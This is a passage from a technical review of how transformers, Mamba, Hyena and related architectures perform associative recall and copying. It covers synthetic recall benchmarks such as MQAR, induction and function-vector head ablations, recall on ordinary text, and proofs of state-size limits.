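where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the gate *g<sub>t</sub>* is 0, the layer ignores the token and keeps its memory unchanged. If it is 1, the token replaces the memory. Older recurrent networks have similar gates, as Gu and Dao point out.

Gu and Dao tested this idea with selective copying, in which the tokens to copy lie at random positions among filler. The layer that carries information through time is separate from the block around it, so they could combine different layers and blocks freely in two-layer models. S4 is the SSM that S4D derives from, and S6 is their name for S4 with selection.

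| Surrounding block | S4 | Hyena's convolution | S6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 18.3% | | 97.0% |
| H3 | 57.0% | 30.1% | 99.7% |
| Mamba | 56.4% | 28.4% | 99.8% |

This experiment is better than a comparison of finished models because it changes one part at a time. Multiplication in the surrounding block helped S4 a good deal, but selection accounted for nearly all the remaining improvement, whichever block was used.

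For their induction test, Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of 16, then tested them on lengths from 64 to 1,048,576. Every model scored 100% at the training length. At 1,024 tokens, the best transformer scored 67.6%, Hyena 44.1% and H3 39.5%, and by 8,192 tokens all three were close to chance. The transformers ran out of memory beyond 16,384 tokens. Mamba still scored 100% at 1,048,576 tokens, about 4,000 times the training length.

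In the one-number case above, a gate that lets in 0.3% of every filler token would still preserve about half of the stored value over 256 tokens. To preserve half over a million tokens, the gate must let in less than a millionth of each. Mamba had therefore learned to shut out filler almost completely, although nothing in its training data required this. The test provides much less evidence about capacity, because the model only has to keep one of 16 possible tokens, or four bits of information, however long the sequence is.

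Gu and Dao found H3 and Hyena about equally good on this test, contrary to the large gap that Poli and colleagues had reported. They also found the two about equal on text, where replacing Hyena's convolution with an SSM made no difference but a better training recipe helped a lot. Mamba matched a strong transformer on text at sizes up to 1.3 billion weights, and mixing in attention layers improved it only slightly. Attention had helped H3 much more, so Mamba may have had fewer weaknesses for attention to correct.

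### Whether small tasks predict scaling

In all three papers, the designers used a few small tasks to guide their work, then tested a handful of models on text. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) tested the link between results on small tasks and results on text at a much larger scale. Its researchers scored 21 small designs on six tasks, then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

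| Task | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| In-context recall | Return the values of several keys in the sequence |
| Fuzzy recall | Do the same when keys and values vary in length |
| Noisy recall | Do the same with irrelevant tokens between pairs |
| Selective copying | Reproduce certain tokens in order and skip the filler |
| Compression | Pack a sequence into one vector from which a feedforward network can rebuild it |
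| Memorization | Learn pairs that stay the same in every sequence |

Poli and colleagues addressed several weaknesses of the earlier tests. They varied the sequence length, the vocabulary and the amount of training data, and averaged the results. They gave all models with a fixed state the same total state size, 4,096 numbers, so that no design could do better merely by having a larger state. They also tried a range of learning rates for each model and kept the best run.

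Mamba was especially good at compression and Hyena at fuzzy recall. Models that alternated two kinds of layer beat all the others on the combined score, by 8.1 percentage points on average. Models that mixed kinds of layer also did better on text than models with only one kind, and the best mixture of Hyena and attention had attention in a quarter of its layers.

Among successive versions of Hyena, those with higher average scores on the small tasks had lower perplexity at every computing budget, and the relation was roughly linear. A smaller comparison between Mamba and a Mamba hybrid showed the same pattern. The relation was noisier across different design families, which is a serious limitation because a forecast from small tasks would be most useful for choosing between families. The improvements to Hyena included adding attention layers and dividing the feedforward layers into specialised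 "experts". Both were already known to help language models, so their success on both measures is not very surprising. Memorization scores did not predict perplexity, perhaps because they hardly varied.

The ranking on text also depended on how the text was divided. When Poli and colleagues trained on single bytes instead of the usual word fragments, the transformer did worse than Mamba and Hyena, even in their pure versions. No single ranking from small tasks could have predicted the results for both bytes and word fragments. The forecast from small tasks also extrapolates from two-block models to much deeper ones, so it cannot cover designs that only work with more layers.

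### Passing and failing for other reasons

A network may fail a recall test because training went badly. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) ran over 3,000 experiments on copying and the harder multi-query recall. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most learning rates and close to their best in a narrow range, while transformers did well across a wide range. Earlier researchers had sometimes missed the narrow range because they tried only a few values. With finer tuning, Mamba solved tasks for which it had seemed too small, but Hyena still trailed transformers when its layers were narrow.

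This sensitivity varies with the task, however. In Gu and Dao's induction test, Mamba learned at both learning rates they tried, while the transformers and Hyena learned only at the lower one. So a low score at one or two learning rates is poor evidence that any of these designs lacks an ability.

A pass can be just as hard to interpret. Gu and Dao credited Mamba's success at induction to its selective layer, but selection alone leaves part of that success unexplained. In the sequence c 9 # 8 j 3 f 1 #, the 8 matters only because it follows the marker #, and a gate that receives only the 8 as input has no information about the marker. The short convolution before Mamba's SSM mixes each token with the few before it, so it could supply that information.

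Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Selective State Space Models*, tested a single S6 layer, without the rest of Mamba, on sequences of 16 tokens drawn from seven symbols. It reached only 68% accuracy after 512 million training sequences. Their own layer, COFFEE, sets its gates according to its state, so a marker can prepare it to store the next token. COFFEE exceeded 99% after about five million sequences, and a version with just 24 trained parameters still reached 99%. A network that small cannot model language, so a network can pass this test with very little of what a language model needs.

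The convolution probably doesn't fully explain Mamba's recall ability, because Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba could still perform multi-query recall without it. In a two-layer model, the first layer's state could also pass the identity of the previous token to the second layer.

Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that a single layer of Mamba could learn recall. Its training curve was mostly smooth, with no clear sign of the abrupt change that accompanies the formation of induction heads in transformers. A single layer of Hyena had also solved recall, even with a vocabulary of 40, but Poli and colleagues left explaining how to future work. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's tests, an ordinary one-layer transformer did no better than guessing, although its loss did drop suddenly during training. Adding a convolution let it solve the task, much as smeared keys had let one-layer transformers form induction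 heads.

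## Recall measured on ordinary text, and the harder task it led to

A small task can rank designs in roughly the right order without measuring anything that matters in language, so researchers have also looked for recall in ordinary text, where nobody has marked the keys and values. Olsson and colleagues measured how much transformers gain from a longer context and linked the gain to induction heads. Arora and colleagues identified the tokens that a model could predict by recall, and found that designs without attention predicted them poorly despite having passed the recall tests.

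### The gain from a longer context

The in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues is a model's loss at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. A model that benefits from context therefore has a negative score. With a score of −0.4 nats, the correct token's probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, for example 30% instead of 20%.

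Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. At first, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the later position than at the earlier one. After somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this gap grew abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. Single-layer transformers had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

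On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better during this period at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would make exactly this mistake, so the mistake is stronger evidence of induction heads than the improvement, which many mechanisms could produce.

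Even so, two things that appear together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may first learn at this point to use several layers together, which would make other mechanisms possible too. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so the coincidence in time is less exact there. The experiment with smeared keys is better evidence, because making induction easier brought the whole change forward. The strongest evidence comes from removing heads, and in small attention-only models almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no such results for their full-scale models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

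| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feedforward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The score is also about the same for a two-layer transformer as for one with 13 billion parameters, although the large model predicts every token better. Large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, and after that their loss falls by about as much as a small model's. The score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model uses its context overall. Large and small models could also reach the same score by different mechanisms, because reducing the loss by another 0.4 nats is probably harder when it is already low.

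### Few-shot learning and copying by meaning

"In-context learning" more often refers to few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, after seeing ten words paired with their opposites, it should give the opposite of an eleventh. Olsson and colleagues thought induction heads might explain this too. In their largest model, they found heads that met the strict definition of an induction head on random tokens but also did more abstract things. One helped to translate sentences. Another worked on lines such as "April lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type.

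Such examples show that the heads can contribute, but not how much a model depends on them. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with another candidate, function vector heads, in 12 transformers with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact internal representation of a task. To find the heads that carry it, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output on prompts with good examples. They then shuffled the answers in the prompt so that the examples were useless, inserted the recorded output, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

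In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors. In the other five, the two groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. But function vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads typically scored just as high on function vectors. This makes simple removal experiments misleading, because removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

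Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads, and vice versa. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads reduced it severely. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

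The result was different for the score of Olsson and colleagues. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the score more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. The two measures of in-context learning depend on partly different heads, so evidence about one does not apply to the other. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected the score no more than removing random heads did. This is surprising given earlier results in small transformers, and it may have to do with the heads that Yin and Steinhardt left in place.

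Induction may still help few-shot learning to develop. In published training snapshots of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

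Copying can also work on units larger than a token. A model may split "waxwing" into the tokens w, ax and wing. An ordinary induction head would copy them one at a time, which is little help in translation because the word in the other language may have a different number of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy the whole word. They used an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input. The original prompt contained random tokens followed by a word, then the same random tokens again. They took each head's output from just before the word was due to reappear and inserted it into a prompt without the earlier copy. They then checked whether the word's second token became more likely, since a head that copies only the next token would not help with the one after it.

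In four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the heads best at copying words were mostly different from those best at copying single random tokens. In Meta's Llama 2, the heads that copied single tokens tended to attend to the token they were about to copy (a correlation of 0.63), while the heads that copied words tended to attend to the word's last token (0.44), where models usually store its meaning.

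Removing heads separated the two kinds of copying more clearly. The models read a list of ten words and then had to continue a second list, which might contain the same words, their translations, their synonyms or their opposites. Without its word-copying heads, Llama 2 did worse at translations, synonyms and opposites but could still copy nonsense. Without its token-copying heads, it failed at nonsense but could still do the rest. Ordinary English words survived either removal, so the model evidently had two ways to copy them. (In one of the Pythia models, the separation was less clear.)

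When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token-copying heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, Llama 2 paraphrased it, leaving out "not without pleasure" and changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression.

Recall tests with random symbols can test only the copying of exact tokens, because random symbols have no meaning to copy. They are a fair test of whether a model can reproduce a serial number or an unfamiliar name, but they leave out mechanisms that large transformers rely on to copy a familiar word or infer the task behind a set of examples.

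### Tokens that recall can predict

The in-context learning score averages over every kind of token, most of which do not require recall. Arora and colleagues looked for the tokens that do. If a text has mentioned Tim Rice, a model that reads "Tim" again can predict "Rice" by recall. They called a token an "AR hit" (for associative recall) if it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair in the same text. A model learns pairs such as "of the" in training and does not need recall to predict them, so the researchers counted only pairs that occurred at most 1,250 times in 10 billion training tokens. In the Pile, 6.4% of tokens were hits.

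They then trained transformers and several attention-free models, including H3, Hyena and RWKV, on the same data. Arora and colleagues group these three as gated convolutions because each combines multiplication with filters that depend only on distance, though RWKV's developers describe it as a recurrent network. The table gives perplexities for some of the models.

| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Hits | Other tokens | Share of gap due to hits |
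|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73 million | 12.99 | 2.41 | 14.76 | |
| Transformer | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 | |
| H3 | 168 million | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 | 88.4% |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 | 100% |
| RWKV | 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 | 100% |
| Transformer | 1.4 billion | 8.19 | 1.91 | 9.86 | |
| Hyena | 1.4 billion | 9.65 | 3.43 | 11.01 | 40.3% |

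Over all tokens, the smaller Hyena's perplexity was only 0.59 points higher than that of a transformer of similar size. Its perplexity was more than twice the transformer's on hits and slightly lower on other tokens. A Hyena with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on hits than a transformer with one twentieth as many.

The last column is the difference in loss on hits times the proportion of hits, divided by the overall difference in loss. The smaller Hyena's loss on hits was 0.84 nats higher than the transformer's. Multiplying this by 6.4%, the proportion of hits, gives about 0.05 nats, which is as large as the whole gap. Arora and colleagues cap the share at 100% because it would exceed that when a model has a lower loss than the transformer on other tokens.

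Their best-known result is that hits account for 82% of the gap on average. This matches the mean for H3, Hyena and RWKV at the three smaller sizes, from about 70 to 360 million parameters, where individual shares range from 58% to 100%. The mean leaves out the large Hyena, which had also fallen behind on other tokens, so that hits accounted for only 40.3% of its gap. Recall was therefore the main weakness of these designs at small scale, but other weaknesses probably contributed to the gap in larger models.

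The definition of a hit is crude, since it misses recall between synonyms and includes some words that a model could guess from grammar or general knowledge. But the results change as expected under a stricter definition. When hits were limited to word pairs that had occurred just once in training, the perplexity gap between Hyena and the transformer at about 350 million parameters grew from 1.85 to 12.0. Distance also mattered: in a text about the computer game *SubSpace*, both models could complete the name soon after an earlier mention, but only the transformer could do it after more than 1,000 tokens.

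Arora and colleagues also tested whether adding recall would close the gap. In a stripped-down gated convolution model of about 360 million parameters, they replaced three layers with attention applied only to tokens that had occurred earlier in the text. Overall perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the transformer's 9.44, and perplexity on hits fell from 5.98 to 2.35. When the attention was applied to randomly chosen tokens instead, overall perplexity rose to 12.94. Many tokens in a long text are repeats, so the attention was not confined to recall. However, a version that learned to select only 256 positions per text did nearly as well, at 9.59. These results are good evidence that the model lacked recall, because they come from changing the model and not only from comparing designs.

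Newer designs have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, repeated the measurement with DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and two related fast-weight models, each with about 340 million parameters and trained on educational web pages. Only 1.7% of tokens were hits, partly because the text and tokenization differed from those in the earlier measurement. The models' losses were 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than a transformer's on hits, and between 0.04 nats higher and 0.02 nats lower on other tokens.

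With so few hits, recall now accounts for little of the average loss. For DeltaNet, the hits contribute about 0.003 nats to the gap and the other tokens about 0.04, so recall explains only about 7% of it. Kimi Delta Attention, a related model, was slightly better than the transformer overall but still worse at recall. The 82% figure therefore applies to the models and data of 2023, not to networks without attention in general.

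Lindqvist and Orvieto also showed that the remaining weakness is very specific. They compared the models on rare tokens that reappeared at least 512 tokens after their first mention. The fast-weight models were 0.02 to 0.20 nats worse than the transformer when the preceding token was different from the first time, and 0.52 to 0.85 nats worse when it was the same. The transformer's advantage is thus greatest in the situation that defines induction, where A has returned and B should follow.

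Question answering can hide differences in how well models recall text. On part of a trivia test, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in the supporting document with a different one, so a model could not rely on what it had learned in training. When asked the original question, the transformer gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%. When the prompt instead repeated the four words that came before the answer in the document, the scores rose to 73.8% and 60.3%.

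### From one query to many

H3 and Hyena had scored close to 100% on recall tests but did poorly on recall hits in ordinary text. Arora and colleagues attributed the gap to the tests, which, unlike language, had only one query per sequence and a vocabulary of at most about 40 tokens.

Both differences make the old tests easier for a gated convolution. Its filters depend only on distance, so to compare a query with a key ten tokens back, the network has to shift the sequence by ten. Many queries require many different shifts, and each takes up some of the network's width (the number of values it keeps for every token). Attention compares every pair of tokens regardless of distance. A small vocabulary helps because a network wider than the vocabulary can give each token its own place, much as the hand-built H3 layer had one head for each key, but this becomes impossible when the vocabulary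 has thousands of tokens.

Multi-query associative recall (MQAR) restores both difficulties of recall in ordinary text by using many queries per sequence and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models with widths from 64 to 512 on 100,000 sequences and kept the best result from four learning rates.

On sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, attention with a width of 64 solved the task at every length. The gated convolutions scored above 90% only if they were at least as wide as the sequence was long, so at 512 tokens they needed eight times the width that attention did. Arora and colleagues also proved related limits mathematically. The experiments used four learning rates, which may have been too few for some of these designs. But narrow Hyena models still trailed attention after Okpekpe and Orvieto tuned them more finely, so this part of the result seems sound.

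In another experiment, Arora and colleagues fixed the sequence length at 256 tokens and varied the number of pairs from 8 to 64. RetNet, which updates a fast-weight matrix, needed more width as the number of pairs grew. Attention restricted to the last 32 tokens worked well with up to 16 pairs, which fill 32 tokens, and got worse beyond that. The results on text were broadly similar, with RetNet's perplexity on hits (3.01) falling between Hyena's (5.00) and the transformer's (2.16).

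They also gave the task to two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters, RWKV and Llama 2, without training them on it. Each text had 1,024 tokens and between 16 and 256 pairs. RWKV's predictions became steadily worse as the number of pairs increased, while Llama 2's hardly changed. The two models had different training data, so the difference can't be attributed to their designs alone, but the result does show that the difficulty is not limited to tiny networks trained on random symbols.

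### How much a fixed state can recall

Width is only an indirect measure of memory. In 2024, the group that introduced MQAR released Based, a language model with an adjustable amount of memory. Based combines linear attention with standard attention over a short window of recent tokens. Lengthening the window, or the keys in the linear attention, increases how much the model stores. As the researchers increased these settings, recall improved until it approached that of full attention, but the model also needed more memory to generate text. They described this as a trade-off between recall and efficiency, in which a designer can choose the balance.

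Lindqvist and Orvieto later estimated the rate of exchange. They trained linear attention and DeltaNet on MQAR with different state sizes and counted how many pairs the models could retrieve. With 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary, the number was about

pairs = state size / 32

A state of 256 numbers therefore held about 8 pairs, one of 1,024 about 32, and one of 4,096 about 128. For linear attention, this relation stayed much the same when the number of trained parameters changed from 0.27 to 4.4 million with the state size fixed. State size and parameter count usually grow together, but this test shows that recall depended mainly on state size and much less on the number of parameters. Accuracy declined gradually as the number of pairs rose, which is consistent with interference between stored pairs.

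With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, each pair took slightly more room, about 36 numbers. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that Mamba's state and token vectors must both grow with the vocabulary.

From this rate, Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that one layer of their language models could hold about 3,600 pairs. They tested this by training single layers on sequences with 4,096 pairs. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of them and linear attention retrieved 3,018. So a single layer of a fairly small model can hold far more pairs than most texts of a few thousand tokens require.

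If the models have room for so many pairs, lack of space can't be the main reason they do worse than transformers on rare word pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto argue that ordinary training does too little to make the models use this space, since only 1.7% of tokens reward exact recall. To test this, in the last fifth of training they repeated some sentences within the text and gave more weight to tokens that a longer context makes easier to predict. Together, the two changes brought the loss on distant hits down to the level of a transformer with standard training, though performance on text in general got slightly worse. The models had the same architecture and state size as before and were trained on the same number of tokens.

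A transformer learned to copy from its context with ordinary training, so a model's design still seems to affect how easily it learns recall, as well as how much it can store. MQAR measures only what a model can do after direct training on recall, and a language model may never develop that ability.

### MQAR scores in 2026

MQAR has become a routine test for new designs. *Memory by Design* (2026), which introduces a layer based on Bayesian statistics, uses what it calls the "canonical" generator from *Zoology*, with 4 to 64 pairs per sequence. Others have made the task harder. In *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026), a quarter of each sequence's length gives the number of pairs, so the longest sequences, with 4,096 tokens, have 1,024 pairs. One variant of the model produced these scores:

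| Sequence length | Pairs | Accuracy | Pairs recalled, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 256 | 99.9% | 256 |
| 2,048 | 512 | 95.5% | 489 |
| 3,072 | 768 | 78.2% | 601 |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 57.2% | 586 |

The last column, which is accuracy multiplied by the number of pairs, levels off at about 600. This suggests that accuracy falls because the model's memory is full. The model would have scored almost perfectly if the test had stopped at 256 pairs, as H3 did on tests with vocabularies of at most ten.

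Log-linear attention is a compromise between a fixed-size state and a memory that keeps every token. It stores several fast-weight matrices, each summarising one stretch of text. After 15 tokens, for example, it has one matrix for the oldest eight tokens, one for the next four, one for the next two and one for the latest token. The number of matrices grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but old tokens share a matrix with many others, which makes them harder to retrieve.

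Islam and Cong (2026), in *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention*, added a second set of matrices with the sizes reversed, so that the earliest tokens are also in small groups. Over ten training runs, mean accuracy on MQAR rose from 76.37% to 96.12%. The test probably favours this change, because in Arora and colleagues' version all the pairs come at the start of the sequence, where the added matrices are most detailed. But the benefit was not limited to MQAR. Islam and Cong also trained language models and tested them on finding facts hidden in long texts. With 6,144 tokens, the average score on six such tests rose from 26.97% to 50.03%.

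The older test with a single query is still in use, and a recent example shows that it can be badly misleading. In *HiPPO Zoo*, Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026) built several small models that summarise past inputs with polynomials, an approach from which many state-space models developed. One variant, which has an explicit memory for keys and values, scored 100% on associative recall, while an LSTM, a state-space model and a transformer of about the same size stayed near the chance level of 33%.

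The variant with perfect recall had a perplexity of 20.41 on ordinary text, predicted one character at a time, compared with 5.54 for Mamba. Another polynomial model, which had scored only 20.4% on recall, reached a perplexity of 6.80. The transformer's failure at recall was also uninformative, because it had only 27,000 parameters, and Goffinet and colleagues found that transformers needed position information and enough layers to do the task.

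### A copying head at the output

Most of this research tries to give other designs the recall that transformers already have. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that transformers' own recall also has room for improvement. In a large collection of educational web pages, about 60% of tokens had already occurred within the previous 4,000 or so. This criterion is much looser than that of Arora and colleagues, since it includes every repeated "the", but it shows how often copying an earlier token could in principle give the right next token. Standard transformers nevertheless failed a very simple copying task when the vocabulary was large.

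Godey and Artzi blame the output layer, which has to turn a fairly short vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They added a copying head that chooses a position in the context instead. Like an attention head, it compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. If it gives position τ the weight α(τ), the probability of copying token *v* is the total weight of all the positions that contain *v*:

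*p*<sub>copy</sub>(*v*) = Σ<sub>τ: *x*<sub>τ</sub> = *v*</sub> α(τ)

The model then mixes this with the ordinary prediction:

*p*(*v*) = (1 − λ) *p*<sub>ordinary</sub>(*v*) + λ *p*<sub>copy</sub>(*v*)

The model sets λ, between 0 and 1, for each prediction. In the sequence c 9 k 8 k, suppose the ordinary output gives 8 a probability of 5%, the copying head puts 95% of its weight on the 8, and λ is 0.8. The final probability of 8 is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 77%. The head has no built-in rule for finding the token that followed the earlier k, so the layers below must give the 8 a key that reflects the k before it, as they do for an induction head.

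Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying head lowered perplexity at every size. At the largest size, it lowered perplexity on documents unlike the training data by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. That word has often appeared earlier in the passage. Gains on most other tests were smaller.

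The copying head helped most in models whose attention covered only the last 256 tokens. Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in filler text of up to 64,000 tokens and asked for it at the end. A model with this short window found the number 14.3% of the time without the copying head and 99.4% with it. With full attention, the score rose only from 49.7% to 54.8%. The head gave the short-window models access to the whole text, which they had lacked, so their improvement is weak evidence about whether copying is hard for an ordinary transformer. The smaller gains with full attention are better evidence.

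The models with a copying head also relied on fewer induction heads in their other layers. Godey and Artzi think this is because the copying head does some of what induction heads do. That would fit the view that transformers develop induction heads because copying helps them predict text, and develop fewer when something else does the copying.

Copying accounts for only part of the lower perplexity, though, because the models also became better at predicting tokens they did not copy. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the benefit to the copying head's effect on training. An ordinary output layer discards much of the error signal before it reaches the rest of the network, and the copying head gives the signal a second path.

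## Proofs of how much attention and fixed-size states can recall

Unlike a score on a recall test, a proof can establish how much memory any network would need, however good its training.

### The smallest state that can hold the pairs

Suppose a recurrent network reads *N* pairs with known keys, and each value is one of *V* possibilities. There are *V*<sup>*N*</sup> ways to fill in the values. If two of these lists left the network in the same state, it would give the same answers to every later query. But the lists differ in the value of at least one key, so a query for that key would get a wrong answer for one of them. The network therefore needs a different state for every list. A state of *b* bits has 2<sup>*b*</sup> possible settings, so

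*b* ≥ *N* log<sub>2</sub> *V*

With 4,096 possible values, each value takes 12 bits, so storing 32 pairs takes at least 384 bits, the capacity of twelve 32-bit numbers. Doubling the number of pairs doubles this minimum.

This argument needs only one query at the end, as long as any key could be the query. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, proved a version of it using a problem from communication theory called INDEX. Alice has a string of *N* bits, Bob has a position *i*, and Alice may send Bob one message, after which Bob must name bit *i*. The message has to grow in proportion to *N*, even if Bob needs to be right only two thirds of the time. Alice could turn her string into pairs of a position and a bit, run a recurrent model on them, and send its state to Bob as the message. Bob would then enter *i*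 as the query. The state must therefore also grow in proportion to *N*, even if the model is allowed some errors.

Attention also needs this much storage, but its storage grows with the input, because a layer of width *d* stores 2*d* numbers per token for the keys and values. According to Arora and colleagues' formulas, a Mamba layer stores 2*ds* numbers at any input length, where *s* is the state dimension. The table assumes a width of 64, a state dimension of 16, 16 bits per number and two tokens per pair.

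| Pairs | Minimum, in bits | Attention layer, in bits | Mamba layer, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 384 | 131,072 | 32,768 |
| 256 | 3,072 | 1,048,576 | 32,768 |
| 1,024 | 12,288 | 4,194,304 | 32,768 |

By this count, even the small Mamba layer has room for about 2,700 pairs. Real networks store far fewer pairs than the limit. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that a state of 4,096 numbers held about 128 pairs, while the limit at 16 bits per number is more than 5,000. The limit allows for any encoding, however complicated, whereas fast-weight networks add up outer products that interfere with each other.

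Some of this interference is avoidable. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) shows that linear attention is the best linear memory only if all the keys are at right angles to each other. A least-squares fit recalls every pair exactly even when the keys are only linearly independent, such as (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). But it requires inverting a matrix at every step, and the number of pairs it can recall exactly is still limited to the number of entries in a key.

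### Copying by matching short runs of tokens

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) applied the counting argument to copying and proved that a small transformer can copy very long strings. In its version of the task, a model reads a string of *L* random tokens from an alphabet of *D* tokens, then a marker, and then writes out the string. Unlike in the 2014 copy task, each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can use the tokens it has just written to find its place in the string.

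When copying a string, an induction head that matches only the current token would sometimes continue from the wrong position. In the string c 9 k 9 j, for example, both k and j follow a 9, so a match on 9 alone is ambiguous. Matching on k 9 removes the ambiguity because only j follows that pair. Jelassi and colleagues' construction matches the last *n* tokens and needs two layers.

In the first layer, each head averages the most recent tokens, and the heads differ in how many they cover. If **h**<sub>*t*</sub> is the average of the last *t* token vectors at position *i*, then

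(*t* + 1) **h**<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *t* **h**<sub>*t*</sub> = **x**<sub>*i*−*t*</sub>

so two averages are enough to recover the single token *t* places back. The layer uses this to build a key from the *n* tokens before each position and a query from the latest *n* tokens. The second layer attends to the position whose key matches the query and copies the token there. (The markers at the start of the string and of the copy guide the first *n* steps, when there is too little output to match.) With *n* = 1, this is the ordinary induction circuit.

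The method can fail only if the string contains the same run of *n* tokens twice. In a random string, this happens with probability less than *L*<sup>2</sup> / *D*<sup>*n*</sup>. For 300 letters from an alphabet of 26, the probability is below 0.8% with runs of five and below 0.03% with runs of six. Each extra letter divides the bound by 26, so the transformer's width only has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length. Its stored keys and values still grow with every token, as the counting argument requires.

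For models with a fixed state, Jelassi and colleagues allow any rule for updating the state, any number of trained weights and unlimited computation. Once such a model has read the marker, its state determines everything it will write. If there are |*S*| possible states, it can write at most |*S*| different strings, so

share of strings copied correctly ≤ |*S*| / *D*<sup>*L*</sup>

A state that is one bit too small can copy at most half of all strings, and one that is ten bits too small can copy at most one in 1,024.

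This is less severe than it sounds, because one wrong token makes the whole string count as wrong. In the example with 32 pairs, a state of 374 bits is ten bits too small, but 372 of those bits can store 31 of the values exactly. A network with that state could therefore answer 31 of the 32 possible queries correctly.

### Copying in trained models

Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't show whether training finds the transformer's solution, or whether real fixed-state models are small enough for the limit to matter. They therefore trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters each, and an LSTM with about 40 million, the largest LSTM they managed to train.

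To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about a hundred times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM didn't learn at all. On strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed ten times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM needed a hundred times as many.

After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, all the models copied strings of that length perfectly, but they differed on longer ones. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost immediately beyond 50 tokens, while that of the transformers declined more gradually. The best transformer, which had some heads restricted to the most recent tokens as in the proof, was still almost perfect at 1,000 tokens.

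Lack of space cannot explain Mamba's failures. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, which would fit in 45 numbers of 32 bits, while the Mamba model's 24 layers held about 1.6 million numbers by the formula above. The experiment is good evidence that transformers learn to copy more easily, but it does not test the lower bound.

Jelassi and colleagues tested whether the best transformer matched runs of tokens by giving it strings in which one run occurred twice. Accuracy changed little when the repeated run had up to four tokens but fell when it had five or more, as it would for a model that matches five tokens. This is strong evidence that the model matches runs, but only for this design. Its six restricted heads together cover the last six tokens, so matching a run of about that length was an obvious solution to learn.

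Another experiment varied how much the models had to remember by moving the key, a short run of tokens taken from a string. The models had to write the tokens that followed the key in the string. When the key came after the string, the transformers, trained on up to 30 tokens, still did well at 100, while Mamba and the LSTM did poorly beyond their training length. When the key came first, Mamba and the LSTM handled longer strings perfectly and beat some of the transformers. A model needs very little memory when it has the key in advance, as in the "Induction Head" task of Fu and colleagues.

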